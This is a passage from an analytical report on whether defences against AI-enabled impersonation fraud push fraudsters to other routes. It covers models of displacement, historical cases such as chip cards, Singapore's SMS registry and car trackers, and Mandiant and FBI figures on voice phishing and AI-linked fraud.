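| All 1,000 switch | €0 | €480,000 | €480,000 | 0.96 |
| 400 switch, and each voice fraud costs €13,750 | €60,000 | €440,000 | €500,000 | 1 |

If 400 attempts switched, the face check would reduce total harm unless the average voice fraud cost at least €13,750, more than twice the assumed figure. If all 1,000 switched, that threshold would fall to €6,250. A bank that is unsure how much a voice fraud costs can therefore be fairly confident that the check helps if 400 attempts switch, but it can't be if all 1,000 do.

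Even when the ratio is below one, switching can greatly reduce the savings. The face check would have saved €400,000 if nobody had switched, but with 400 attempts switching it saves only €248,000.

Criminologists use a similar measure, the weighted displacement quotient, for crime that moves from one place to another. It divides the change in crime in the surrounding area by the change in the area that received the improvements (Cahill, 2011, *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement From Public Housing*). A result between 0 and −1 means some crime moved, but less than the improvements prevented. This corresponds to a displacement ratio between 0 and 1, apart from the minus sign.

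The quotient also accounts for what would have happened anyway by measuring both changes against a comparison area. Suppose fraud fell by 20% over the same year at a similar bank that changed nothing. The first bank's face losses would then probably have fallen to €400,000 without the new check, so the check removed only €340,000. This raises the ratio from 0.44 to 0.56, although the bank's own figures are the same.

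Closing one route can also reduce harm on others. Bowers and Johnson (2003), who developed the quotient, call this a diffusion of benefit in *The geographical movement of a crime*. A fraudster who hears that a bank has new defences against AI fakes might wrongly assume that they cover the phone line too, and leave it alone. Voice losses would then fall along with face losses, and the displacement ratio would be negative.

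### Replaceable routes and necessary steps

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares security to the defence of a city. If the city has one wall of varying height, whether an enemy gets in depends on the wall's lowest point. Economists call this a *weakest-link* problem. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it is a *best-shot* problem. Varian builds on 1983 work by Jack Hirshleifer, who studied how much people contribute to a shared defence in each case.

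If a fraudster can get into an account by faking either a face or a voice, the account is only as secure as the weaker of the two checks. Varian shows that, in a weakest-link problem, the party with the least to gain from security relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. Suppose a bank is willing to pay for a check that stops 98% of fakes, but the company that runs its phone line doesn't bear the losses and will pay only for one that stops half. Fraudsters will use the phone, and the bank's extra spending will be wasted. Varian also finds that reliability falls as more parties with different costs join, because it becomes more likely that one of them finds security very expensive.

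A weakest-link model assumes that attackers can easily find and use the least protected route. In the invented example, most attackers could not profitably switch to the phone line, so the face check halved total losses even though that line stayed open. If all attackers switch, losses barely fall, which is much closer to the model's prediction.

Some frauds instead consist of steps that must all succeed. Suppose an impostor writes to a company's finance chief posing as her boss, phones her posing as a lawyer, and then has to collect the money before a bank stops the transfer. If these steps work 50%, 60% and 40% of the time, the whole fraud works 12% of the time. A detector that catches nine out of ten fake calls would reduce this to 1.2%, even though it does nothing about the message or the transfer.

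But the call is necessary only if the impostor has no substitute for it. If a forged letter from the lawyer would work 30% of the time, he can send that instead and still succeed in 6% of attempts. The detector then halves his chances instead of cutting them by 90%. The Fideuram fraudsters might have managed without a voice clone, but they had no substitute for bank accounts that could receive tens of millions of euros.

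### Fixing one weak link at a time

A defender doesn't have to close every route at once. Böhme and Moore (2010) model a contest over many rounds. In each round, the defender decides which threats to block, and the attacker then uses the cheapest one left open if it is profitable. The attacker knows what each attack costs, while the defender can only estimate it.

In one set of calculations, there are 25 possible attacks. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. A defender who knows the costs exactly blocks the 11 cheapest attacks and suffers none. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the other 14 would be unprofitable, so the defender can safely leave them open.

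Uncertainty changes the best strategy. When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who can invest only once blocks 12 threats, while one who can add defences later blocks nine at first and waits to see where the attacker goes. The second defender suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the first, but gets a 53% return on security spending rather than 31%, because less of the money goes on threats that never appear. When uncertainty is high, the defender who can invest only once blocks nothing, while the one who can add defences later still blocks seven threats at the start.

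Böhme and Moore use British payment cards as a real example of fraud moving after banks close a weakness. Their model suggests that a bank could reasonably improve its face check first and wait to see whether fraudsters turn to voice. But in the invented example, customers would lose €192,000 to voice fraud during a year of waiting. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the costs weak security imposes on others.

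Their model also has a single defender who can fix every weakness and see which one the attacker used. A bank can change its app and its call centre, but not the phone on which a customer hears a cloned voice. If the bank's fraud reports record only "impersonation", it may not find out that attackers have switched routes.

### Why many possible frauds do not happen

Far fewer people are victims of fraud than would be if every open route led to an attack. Herley argues that this is because many possible attacks are unprofitable. Some attacks, such as spam, can reach a million people for little more than the cost of reaching a thousand. Others take work for each victim, so the attacker needs an easy way to tell who is worth attacking.

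Suppose an attempt costs €300 and a successful one brings in €6,000. The attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even. If only one person in 10,000 would fall for the fraud and has money he could take, he has to find clues that are about 500 times as common among those people as among everyone else. A job title or postcode is unlikely to be that informative. Most people who would fall for the fraud never receive the call, because he can't identify them.

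Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that an attacker who has to work on each victim individually needs targets who are both unusually valuable and easy to identify, such as the chairman of a private bank. A retired teacher with €6,000 in savings meets neither condition, but many people like her could be worth attacking if software did the work.

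A thief who gets into an account must also get the money out. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, point out that US rules protect customers whose bank passwords are stolen, and that banks can reverse transfers the customer did not make. Thieves therefore rely on money mules, people who receive the transfer, often without realising it is stolen, and send the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. When the bank takes back the first transfer, the mule bears the loss. According to *Phishing and Money Mules*, recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, appears to be what limits online fraud. Herley notes that each mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce.

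This argument fits an impostor who poses as a customer better than one who poses as a customer's boss. At Fideuram, the real chairman ordered the payments, so the bank could not simply say that it had never authorised them. Imitating a boss or relative may therefore appeal to fraudsters partly because it avoids one obstacle that password thieves face, although the Fideuram fraudsters still needed accounts to receive the money.

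### How AI could make switching easier

In the invented example, the fraudsters behind 600 attempts kept using faces because switching to voice would have meant paying €450 for a fluent speaker. If software that translates and speaks in a cloned voice cut this cost to €150, they would make €330 on each voice attempt, compared with €40 on each face attempt. They would all switch, and total losses would rise from €252,000 to €480,000. The bank's face check would work as well as before, but almost all its benefit would disappear.

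AI could also let fraudsters make more attempts. The example assumes that fraudsters replace each abandoned face attempt with one voice attempt, but an automated caller might make several in the same time. With 600 attempts still on the face route, about 917 voice attempts, or just under 2.3 for each abandoned face attempt, would bring losses back to €500,000.

Choosing victims well also matters less when attempts are cheaper. If a call costs €3 instead of €300, the attacker breaks even with one success in 2,000. He then needs clues that are only five times as common among suitable victims as among other people, and age or occupation might be enough. Before software could hold a conversation in someone else's voice, Herley classed labour-intensive deception among the crimes that do not scale. His reasoning still holds, but fewer frauds may now be too expensive to attempt.

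A shortage of bank accounts could limit displacement to voice fraud, since fraudsters who use voice clones still need an account to receive the money. Suppose the larger voice frauds need a type of account that can receive €6,000 without raising an alarm, and the fraudsters have only 20 of them, each usable for one payment. In the original example, only 20 of the 32 voice frauds would succeed. Voice losses would be €120,000 instead of €192,000, and the displacement ratio would fall to 0.27.

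The same shortage of mule accounts can also make a better face check useless. Suppose the fraudsters have only 40 accounts, use one per victim, and stop when they run out. Before the bank improves its face check, they steal €5,000 from each of 40 victims, or €200,000. Afterwards they still find 40 victims, most of them by phone, and steal about €230,000, because each voice fraud takes more. If accounts are the limit, closing mule accounts would do more good than checking faces or voices.

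AI may also help fraudsters get around this limit by generating faces that pass the checks for opening accounts under stolen names. A good face check at that point could hinder email and phone fraud as well as video fraud, since all three need somewhere to send the money. But a mule who opens an account with his own face and passport will pass the check.

### Strengthen the face check or cover voice?

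After its first improvement, the bank in the example loses €60,000 a year to fake faces and €192,000 to fake voices. It could try to make the face check perfect or start protecting the phone line. The table shows the effect of each choice if the fraudsters' original costs stayed the same.

| Next measure | What the fraudsters do | Total losses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 attempts by voice, 600 by face | €252,000 |
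| Perfect face check | All 1,000 attempts by voice | €480,000 |
| Voice success cut from 8% to 4% | 400 attempts by voice, 600 by face | €156,000 |
| Voice success cut from 8% to 2% | All 1,000 attempts by face | €100,000 |
| Callback that stops three-quarters of frauds on both routes | 400 attempts by voice; the rest quit | €48,000 |

A perfect face check increases total harm because it removes the €40 profit that kept 600 attempts on the well-protected route. Those fraudsters can still make €30 through voice, so they switch. Real fraudsters would not all respond to such a small difference, and some might quit. But even if all 600 attempts stopped, losses would fall only to €192,000. The bank can match that by reducing the success rate of voice attempts from 8% to 5.5%.

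Covering voice is therefore the better choice here, unless the voice defence is very weak. A detector that reduced voice success only from 8% to 7% would save €24,000, while a perfect face check could save €60,000 if it made the remaining fraudsters quit. But if the bank had protected its phone line first, it would have saved nothing, because every fraudster was using faces at that point.

The callback does best because it works on both routes and lowers the success rate enough to make face attempts unprofitable. The assumption that it stops three-quarters of frauds is invented, like the other numbers. A fraudster might also get around the callback by phoning the customer first, posing as the bank's security team and telling her to say yes when the bank rings.

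## What happened when other frauds and crimes lost a route?

In a model, fraudsters switch routes whenever another route is more profitable. Banks, police forces and economists have recorded what real criminals did after losing a route. Payment cards are probably the closest parallel to AI impersonation, because banks made copied cards much harder to use in shops but left online payments almost unchanged.

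### Why a chip protects shops but not websites

A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data for every payment, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copied code is useless for the next payment. Fumiko Hayashi (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, writes that this makes the data virtually impossible to replicate or reuse. In many countries the customer also enters a PIN, which makes a stolen card harder to use.

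Online payments don't use a card's chip. The customer types in the card number, expiry date and security code, so anyone who has those details can try to pay. Chip cards also generally kept a magnetic stripe so that older machines could read them. Criminals could therefore turn from shops with chip readers to websites or to machines that still read stripes.

### Britain and Australia

Britain began to introduce chip cards in 2002 and had almost finished by 2006, according to *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* by Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018). Early figures suggest that some fraud moved to remote purchases. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* reports that online, phone and mail-order fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million in the first half of 2005. Total card fraud fell from £252.6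 million to £219.4 million, so other kinds fell by £53.6 million. If chips caused both changes, the displacement ratio was about 0.38, meaning that remote fraud rose by 38p for every £1 fall in other card fraud.

Some criminals moved their card fraud abroad. Losses at British retailers fell by 67% between 2004 and 2009, according to Electronic Payments International's *A concerted effort to lower payments fraud in the UK*. But fraud abroad on UK cards nearly doubled in two years, according to MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS*, a summary of figures from the British payments association. Most counterfeiters were copying magnetic stripes in Britain for use in countries without chip cards, such as the United States.

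Online fraud is harder to interpret because online shopping was also growing fast. Between 2001 and 2008, losses from online, phone and mail-order fraud rose by 243%, while online sales rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Losses per pound of online sales therefore fell by about 45%. The comparison is rough because only the losses include phone and mail orders, and it starts before chip cards arrived. Still, much of the increase in online fraud would probably have happened without chip cards. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN hits credit card fraud says APACS* reports that this fraud grew by 21% in 2005, more slowly than the year before.

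Losses from online, phone and mail-order card fraud fell from £328.4 million in 2008 to £245.8 million in 2012. The industry credited a new password check at online checkouts, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*. By 2017 the losses had risen to £409.4 million, according to King (2019), *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, but people were also spending much more by card. Total fraud losses per £100 spent on British cards fell from about 14p in 2004 to 12p in 2008 and 7p in 2017, so cards became safer to use even though some criminals had moved to other routes.

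Card fraud took a different course in Australia, where losses rose from 3.8 to 7.5 Australian cents per A$100 spent between 2010 and 2017. By 2017, 85% of card fraud was online or otherwise remote. Australia also offers a better test of where counterfeiters go, because its cash machines got chip readers later than its shops. Shops without chip readers became liable for counterfeit fraud in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016 to change. King describes how counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines because criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes at cash machines. In 2017, after the cash mach­ines' deadline, counterfeit fraud fell to its lowest level since the change to chips began.

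### The United States: no sudden jump online

American card networks made shops liable from October 2015 if someone used a counterfeit chip card at a terminal that couldn't read chips. In many other countries, the rate of online fraud had risen sharply just after chips arrived. In another 2025 briefing for the Kansas City Fed, Hayashi found no such jump for American debit cards.

On Visa, Mastercard and Discover, fraud took $14.30 of every $10,000 spent online by debit card in 2013 and $16.90 in 2015. The figure then rose less than $2 by 2017 and slightly more than $2 by 2019, so it climbed no faster after the change than before. On networks such as STAR, which grew out of cash-machine networks and traditionally use a PIN, fraud rose from $2.10 to $8.50 per $10,000 in the two years before the change and by less than $3 in the two years after.

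Online debit spending on Visa, Mastercard and Discover rose from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, so total losses would have grown fivefold even if no fraudster had changed method and the loss rate had stayed the same.

Chips also didn't reliably reduce the fraud they were meant to stop. Hayashi's Kansas City Fed briefing on in-person payments shows that counterfeit fraud on Visa, Mastercard and Discover debit payments fell from $9.00 per $10,000 in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, then rose to $9.10 in 2021. On the PIN-based networks, it rose from $3.20 to $4.40, then fell to $1.70. In Australia and France, the figure for 2021 was about 10 cents in local currency.

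A criminal can copy a card's stripe onto a counterfeit with a deliberately damaged chip. When the terminal can't read the chip, it may accept the stripe instead. The main American networks also don't require a PIN, and fraud with lost or stolen cards on those networks almost tripled, from $1.60 to $4.50. Hayashi suggests that American fraudsters had less reason to move online because they could still commit fraud in shops. By then, shops and banks had also adopted fairly advanced tools against online fraud, which early adopters of chips had lacked.

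Hayashi's series leaves out credit cards, and Hayashi had to estimate how debit spending divided between shops and websites. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) reports a survey of card networks that includes credit cards and shows a larger shift. In one year, in-person fraud fell by $0.77 billion while remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion. Taken at face value, these figures give a displacement ratio of 1.5, which means the change did more harm than good.

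But spending grew that year. The fraud rates given by Gerdes and colleagues and by King can be used to calculate how much fraud there would have been in 2016 if both rates had stayed at their 2015 levels.

| Type of payment | Fraud in 2015 | Fraud in 2016 | 2016 at the 2015 rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68bn | $2.91bn | $3.79bn | $0.88bn less |
| Remote | $3.40bn | $4.57bn | $3.79bn | $0.78bn more |

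The ratio falls to about 0.9. Even that may be too high, because the remote fraud rate was probably rising before the change. The survey and Hayashi's debit figures may both be right if fraudsters moved online mainly with credit cards. This would fit the overall fraud rates that year, which rose slightly for credit cards and fell for debit cards. American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong* reports that merchants and card networks disagree about whether chips pushed fraud online, and that fraud seemed to start moving online before the change sped up.

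Petrol stations give a clue about the other alternative, the remaining stripe readers. Their deadline for chips was years later than other merchants', so the new liability rule did not affect them at first. But Hayashi and colleagues found that the share of in-person sales reversed for fraud rose there too. They think fraudsters were exploiting stripes while they still could.

Total fraud kept rising. ICBA's *Fed report* (2025) puts losses on American debit cards at $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 and $17.60 in 2023. Part of the increase came from customers moving their spending from shops to websites, where fraud is more common.

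### Europe: a stronger check on the payer

The European Union later protected remote payments as well. Its rules on *strong customer authentication* have applied since 2020, according to the EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025). The payer must usually prove her identity in two different ways, for instance with a password and a phone. For a remote payment, the approval is also valid only for one amount and one recipient, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay himself.

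The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank found that, in 2024, card payments within the European Economic Area were twice as likely to be fraudulent when made without the check. For payments to recipients outside the area, the fraud rate without the check was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments.

Banks may skip the check for certain payments, many of them chosen for their low risk. Fraud was still higher without the check, which suggests that the check works. For credit transfers, however, in which the payer sends money directly from a bank account, fraud rates were higher with the check. The regulators think this is because banks apply it to larger and riskier transfers and skip it when, for example, customers move money between their own accounts.

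Strong authentication does not help when the payer approves a fraudulent payment. Fraudsters tricked the payer in 65% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2023 and 74% in 2024. Total credit-transfer fraud rose by 24% to €2.5 billion, so losses from tricking the payer rose from about €1.3 billion to almost €1.9 billion. All other credit-transfer fraud fell by only about €60 million. Fraudsters switching methods can therefore explain the increase of more than €500 million only if they came from other kinds of crime or stole much more after they switched.

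The data also start in 2022, two years after the rules took effect, so they cannot show how fraudsters first reacted. In 2024, customers bore about 85% of losses on credit transfers, compared with 38% on cards. A fraudster who switches from stealing card details to tricking the cardholder into making a transfer may therefore cost customers more, even if he steals no more than before.

Britain has seen a similar change. In 2025, losses from payments that customers did not authorise fell by 5% to £703.4 million, while losses from payments they were tricked into making rose by 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Fake investments account for about two-thirds of that rise. Some of the people behind them may previously have stolen card details, but it is impossible to tell from these figures.

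### Singapore: from SMS to iMessage

A text message can display a name instead of a phone number, and fraudsters in Singapore used to display the names of real organisations. Since January 2023, phone companies have labelled texts "Likely-SCAM" if they come from organisations outside an official register, the SMS Sender ID Registry. SMS scam cases fell by 70% in three months, the telecoms regulator told ZDNET (*Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing*).

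Other scams increased sharply in the same year. Cases that began on social media rose from 7,539 to 13,725, and another 12,368 began on messaging platforms, mostly WhatsApp (Malay Mail, 2024). Many of these scams had never depended on a false name in a text message, so the increase is not clear evidence of displacement. Telegram cases rose by 137.5% in the first half of 2024, and about 93% of them involved investments, online shopping or jobs, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Telegram scams spike 137.5% in Singapore in first half of 2024*.

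There is better evidence for a smaller shift, in which the channel changed but the story and what recipients saw on screen stayed much the same. In December 2024, police reported at least 17 cases of fraudsters posing as the transport authority to collect unpaid bills. More than half involved online messaging services such as Apple's iMessage. The New Paper's *Don't fall prey* notes that such scams had slowed after the registry began. The registry does not cover iMessage or Google Messages, yet phones show their messages alongside ordinary texts. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025) mentions more than 120 cases on these two services in which fraudsters used the name of SingPost, the postal service.

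In November 2025 the police ordered both companies to block or filter accounts that imitate government agencies, and to make unknown senders' profile names less prominent. Fraudsters were still sending fake courier messages through iMessage in the first half of 2026, from foreign numbers or random-looking email addresses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*. Singapore has since extended its code of practice for messaging services to iMessage, Google's messaging service and two video-calling services, according to Rajah & Tann's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice*.

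A few hundred cases at most is small compared with the national total, which fell from 51,501 scams in 2024 to 37,308 in 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The total fell by another 14.4% in the first half of 2026, compared with the first half of 2025. But Singapore was introducing many other measures, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the registry. Some kinds of fraud increased in that half-year, including two that rely on impersonation. Cases of impostors posing by email as suppliers or bosses rose from 156 to 262, and losses almost tripled to S$57.3 million. Cases of impostors posing as friends, relatives or colleagues on social media and messaging apps rose from 397 to 587.

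### Hidden and known car trackers

Economists have studied car theft more rigorously than the payment figures allow. LoJack is a radio transmitter hidden in a car so that police can track the car if someone steals it. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, compared 57 large American cities between 1981 and 1994. LoJack reached them at different times, partly because it needed official approval in each market, so cities that did not yet have it served as a comparison.

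When the share of cars with trackers rose by one percentage point, car thefts fell by about 20% in the large cities and about 5% in the rest of the state. Other crimes hardly changed. A small share can have a large effect because a thief steals many cars. If 2% of cars have hidden trackers, someone who steals 50 cars has a 64% chance of taking at least one that has a tracker, and police may follow it to the workshop where his partners take apart the others.

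Thieves could not tell which cars had trackers, so owners without trackers were protected too. Ayres and Levitt estimate that the people who bought trackers received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

In Mexico, thieves could more easily guess which cars had LoJack trackers, because Ford fitted them to all new cars of certain models in some states but not in others. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, compared thefts across models and states before and after the change. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the models with trackers in the states where Ford installed them. Extra thefts in neighbouring states offset about 18% of those prevented.

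The contrast suggests that displacement depends partly on whether criminals can recognise a protected target. The two countries also differed in other ways, including their police and their markets for stolen cars, so visibility may not explain the whole difference.

### Metal detectors at airports

American airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988 to jointly estimate the effect on hijackings and other attacks. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased, and so did assassinations.

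The study shows a change of method more directly than the research on cars, where thieves mostly kept their method and changed their target. But its design is weaker, because the detectors arrived everywhere at nearly the same time and left no untreated group for comparison. In February 1973 the United States and Cuba also agreed to prosecute or return hijackers, which would have discouraged hijacking even without the detectors. A count of incidents also does not measure total harm, since an assassination and a hijacking that ends peacefully each count as one.

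### What reviews of crime prevention found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder, such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Across 574 checks for side effects, displacement appeared in 26% and benefits to unprotected places or targets in 27%. Only 13 studies had enough data to compare gains with losses. When crime moved to other places in those studies, the amount that moved was usually smaller than the amount the measure had prevented.

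The 26% is the share of checks that found some displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved. A small study could miss displacement scattered over a wide area. Most research looks at nearby streets, where police records make crime easy to count, so it would miss a burglar who has taken up online fraud.

Later reviews of place-based policing were at least as encouraging. *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) combined 65 studies of extra policing in small high-crime areas and found that surrounding areas tended to benefit too.

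*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in Bogotá. The city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better services such as lighting and cleaning, both, or neither. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, and the researchers could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2% or 3%. However, there were signs that murder and rape fell by about 5% across the city. The researchers suggest that people who commit crimes for money are more likely to go elsewhere than people who act out of anger or impulse.

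### How strong is each kind of evidence?

The table ranks the evidence by how well it separates a measure's effect from other changes at the time. Guerette and Bowers's review has no single rank because it combines strong and weak studies.

| Evidence, strongest first | Comparison | Main weakness | Where the harm went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá streets | Streets chosen at random | Effects on neighbouring streets are hard to measure precisely | Property crime to nearby streets |
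| Trackers in Mexico | Car models and states with and without trackers | Ford chose the models and states | Some thefts to neighbouring states |
| Trackers in the United States | Cities that got trackers at different times | Timing was not random | Little displacement; unprotected cars benefited |
| Airport metal detectors | Attacks before and after one date | No untreated group; agreement with Cuba | Other hostage-taking; assassinations |
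| Australian cash machines, American petrol stations | Places that got chip readers late | Few places; other changes at the same time | Remaining stripe readers |
| Chip cards nationally | Fraud before and after | Growth of online shopping | Online and abroad; amount disputed |
| Singapore's SMS registry | Scams before and after | Many other measures; few identified cases | iMessage and similar services |
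| Strong authentication in Europe | Payments with and without the check | Riskier payments get the check; no data before 2022 | Possibly towards deceiving payers |

The strongest studies cover the crimes least like AI impersonation. To switch routes, a car thief in Mexico had to find cars in another state and a burglar in Bogotá had to walk to another street, while an impersonator can switch from his desk. Low displacement of street crime is therefore weak grounds for expecting low displacement between face and voice impersonation. The payment figures are weaker evidence of cause, but they cover criminals who could switch routes about as easily as an impersonator can.

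### What carries over to AI impersonation

The damaged chips are the most useful warning because they show that an attacker can fail a strong check on purpose to reach a weaker one. A terminal that reads the stripe when the chip fails has this weakness, and so does a bank that sends customers to an easier phone check when the face check rejects them. The American figures suggest that such a fallback can cancel much of the benefit of a good defence for years, even when almost everyone has the defence.

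Singapore's experience applies most directly to messages. A recipient may not notice which service delivered a text, and a bookkeeper may not think about whether a voice reached her by phone or messaging app. If fraudsters can use the same story and the victim sees or hears almost the same thing, switching channels takes little effort. Moving from written messages to live video calls takes new software and practice, so fraudsters should do it less readily.

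LoJack, a tracker hidden in cars, is a more hopeful example of secrecy. Suppose a bank ran a synthetic-speech detector on a random tenth of its calls, or rang back a random tenth of customers who asked for large transfers, without telling callers which. Fraudsters could not avoid the checked calls, and the risk of being caught might deter them from making others. But LoJack worked partly because police could find the thief. A fraudster abroad who loses one call in ten may just make more calls, especially if software makes them.

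If the researchers are right about Bogotá, motive also affects whether crime is displaced. Displacement then seems most likely in payment fraud, while someone who makes fake nudes out of anger might give up if the images became hard to make or share.

The payment figures show that growth can be mistaken for displacement. The American figures for 2016 showed more harm, but slightly less once spending was taken into account. Cheaper voice cloning could mislead investigators in the same way as the growth of online shopping. If voice fraud doubled after banks improved their face checks, fraudsters might have switched to voice, or cloning might have become so easy that voice fraud would have doubled anyway. To tell which, investigators would need data on attempts and losses for each modality from before and after the change, ideally including data from similar banks that had not changed their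 face checks.

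## Do the figures on AI impersonation show attackers switching?

Organisations that count fraud rarely record whether a fraudster cloned a voice or faked a face. Some record the channel, such as email or phone, and one well-known set of figures from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates computer break-ins, seems to show attackers moving between channels.

### Fewer emails, more phone calls

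Mandiant classifies break-ins by how the attacker first got in. In email phishing, the attacker emails someone to trick them into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. In voice phishing, the attacker phones them instead. Email phishing accounted for 22% of break-ins in 2022, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a news article on the firm's annual report. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the share at 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Voice phishing reached 11% of break-ins in 2025, second to attacks on software flaws, which accounted for 32%.

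Kutscher (2026), a Mandiant vice president, links the two changes in the summary *M-Trends 2026*, saying that attackers turned to the phone as automated defences against malicious email improved. A filter can check millions of emails for suspicious links, but a caller can adapt his story to each answer, and software usually doesn't monitor the call. If Kutscher is right, this is displacement from a protected channel to an unprotected one.

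But the percentages are shares of one firm's cases, not counts of attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that they cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the method. If email phishing led to 140 of 1,000 break-ins one year and 140 of 2,000 the next, its share would halve even though the number of break-ins it caused stayed the same.

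Financially motivated groups fell from 55% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2024 to 41% in 2025, while espionage groups rose from 8% to 16%. If only the financially motivated groups had used email phishing, and their habits had stayed the same, the email share would have fallen from 14% to about 10%, a drop less than half as large as the actual one. This calculation is rough because Mandiant's percentages count groups rather than break-ins, but it suggests that the changing mix of attackers does not explain the whole fall.

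The figures also leave out failed attempts. If filters stopped more phishing emails and no attacker changed method, email's share of break-ins would fall and every other method's share would rise slightly. If email's share fell by eight percentage points this way, voice phishing's share would rise only from about 10% to 11%, much less than the "significant surge" Kutscher describes. So attackers probably made more successful calls, relative to other methods, than the year before.

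The attackers who used voice phishing may not have been the same ones who used to send emails. The share of cases that began with stolen passwords also fell, from 16% in Mandiant's previous annual report to 9%, so voice phishing could have replaced some of those attacks. Another 10% of break-ins began with access that a different group had already gained. If that group got in by email, the email may not appear in the phishing figure, although Mandiant's examples of how such groups get in are harmful advertisements and fake browser updates.

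A few busy groups can also shift the numbers. Voice phishing accounted for 23% of break-ins to cloud services and email phishing for 15%. SecurityWeek attributes the large voice share mainly to two groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider. Neither SecurityWeek nor Kutscher reports that these groups tried email first and gave up.

### Did better email filters cause the change?

Stronger logins may have mattered as much as email filters. Many companies now require a code or a device as well as a password, so a password stolen by email may no longer be enough. Kutscher describes groups that get around this by phoning a company's IT help desk, much as Clorox alleged in its lawsuit. Help Net Security adds that callers ask staff to reset passwords and also to change the second login step.

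This would still be displacement, but stronger logins would have caused it, not email filters. A company might look for ways to screen calls if filters drove attackers to the phone, but if stronger logins did, it should first make its help desk stricter about resets.

Neither explanation requires a voice clone, since a help-desk worker at a large company has probably never heard the employee's voice. Mandiant's category covers any phone call that tricks someone, including one in the caller's own voice, although one press article, *Voice-Based Phishing Sees a "Significant Surge"* (Rowe, 2026), describes the calls as "voice fakery".

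Mandiant itself attributes most successful break-ins to ordinary human and system failures, and it did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. It did find attackers using AI to research targets, write persuasive messages and develop malicious software. Its judgement covers break-ins to computer networks, not payment fraud, so it is weak evidence of how often someone clones a boss's voice to ask for money.

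Mandiant's figures are therefore reasonable evidence that better defences helped push intruders towards the phone, but not that intruders moved towards imitating voices.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related fraud

In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center began counting complaints that mention AI. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

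| Type of fraud | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses from this type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |

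*Business email compromise* is the FBI's term for frauds like the one aimed at the furniture maker's bookkeeper, and despite its name it includes fraud by phone and video meeting. The average loss was about $224,000 in the 135 complaints that mention AI, compared with $123,000 in all such complaints. Fraudsters may save AI for richer targets, or companies that lose more may investigate more thoroughly and notice the use of AI more often. There are also so few cases that one more fraud the size of Arup's would have almost doubled the total loss.

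A single year cannot show a trend, and the second year's figure will be hard to interpret too. Suppose that each year 200,000 people who complain to the FBI were targeted with AI, and one in ten of them realises this. The FBI would count 20,000 complaints as involving AI. If news coverage then made people more alert and one in five realised it, the count would double without any increase in AI fraud.

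The FBI applies the label when a complaint refers to AI, so it can label frauds that didn't involve AI and miss ones that did. Victims may not know that a chatbot wrote the messages they received. The FBI argues that many victims don't notice the AI, citing the gap between $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment fraud. The gap alone doesn't show this, because some of those frauds may not have involved AI.

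Other complaints may mention AI when the fraudster didn't use it, for example because the victim lost money to a fake app advertised as "AI trading". PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* concludes that the FBI's figure is almost certainly too low. That is likely, because good clones are hard to recognise, but nobody has checked a sample of the complaints to count how many left out AI that was used and how many mentioned AI that wasn't.

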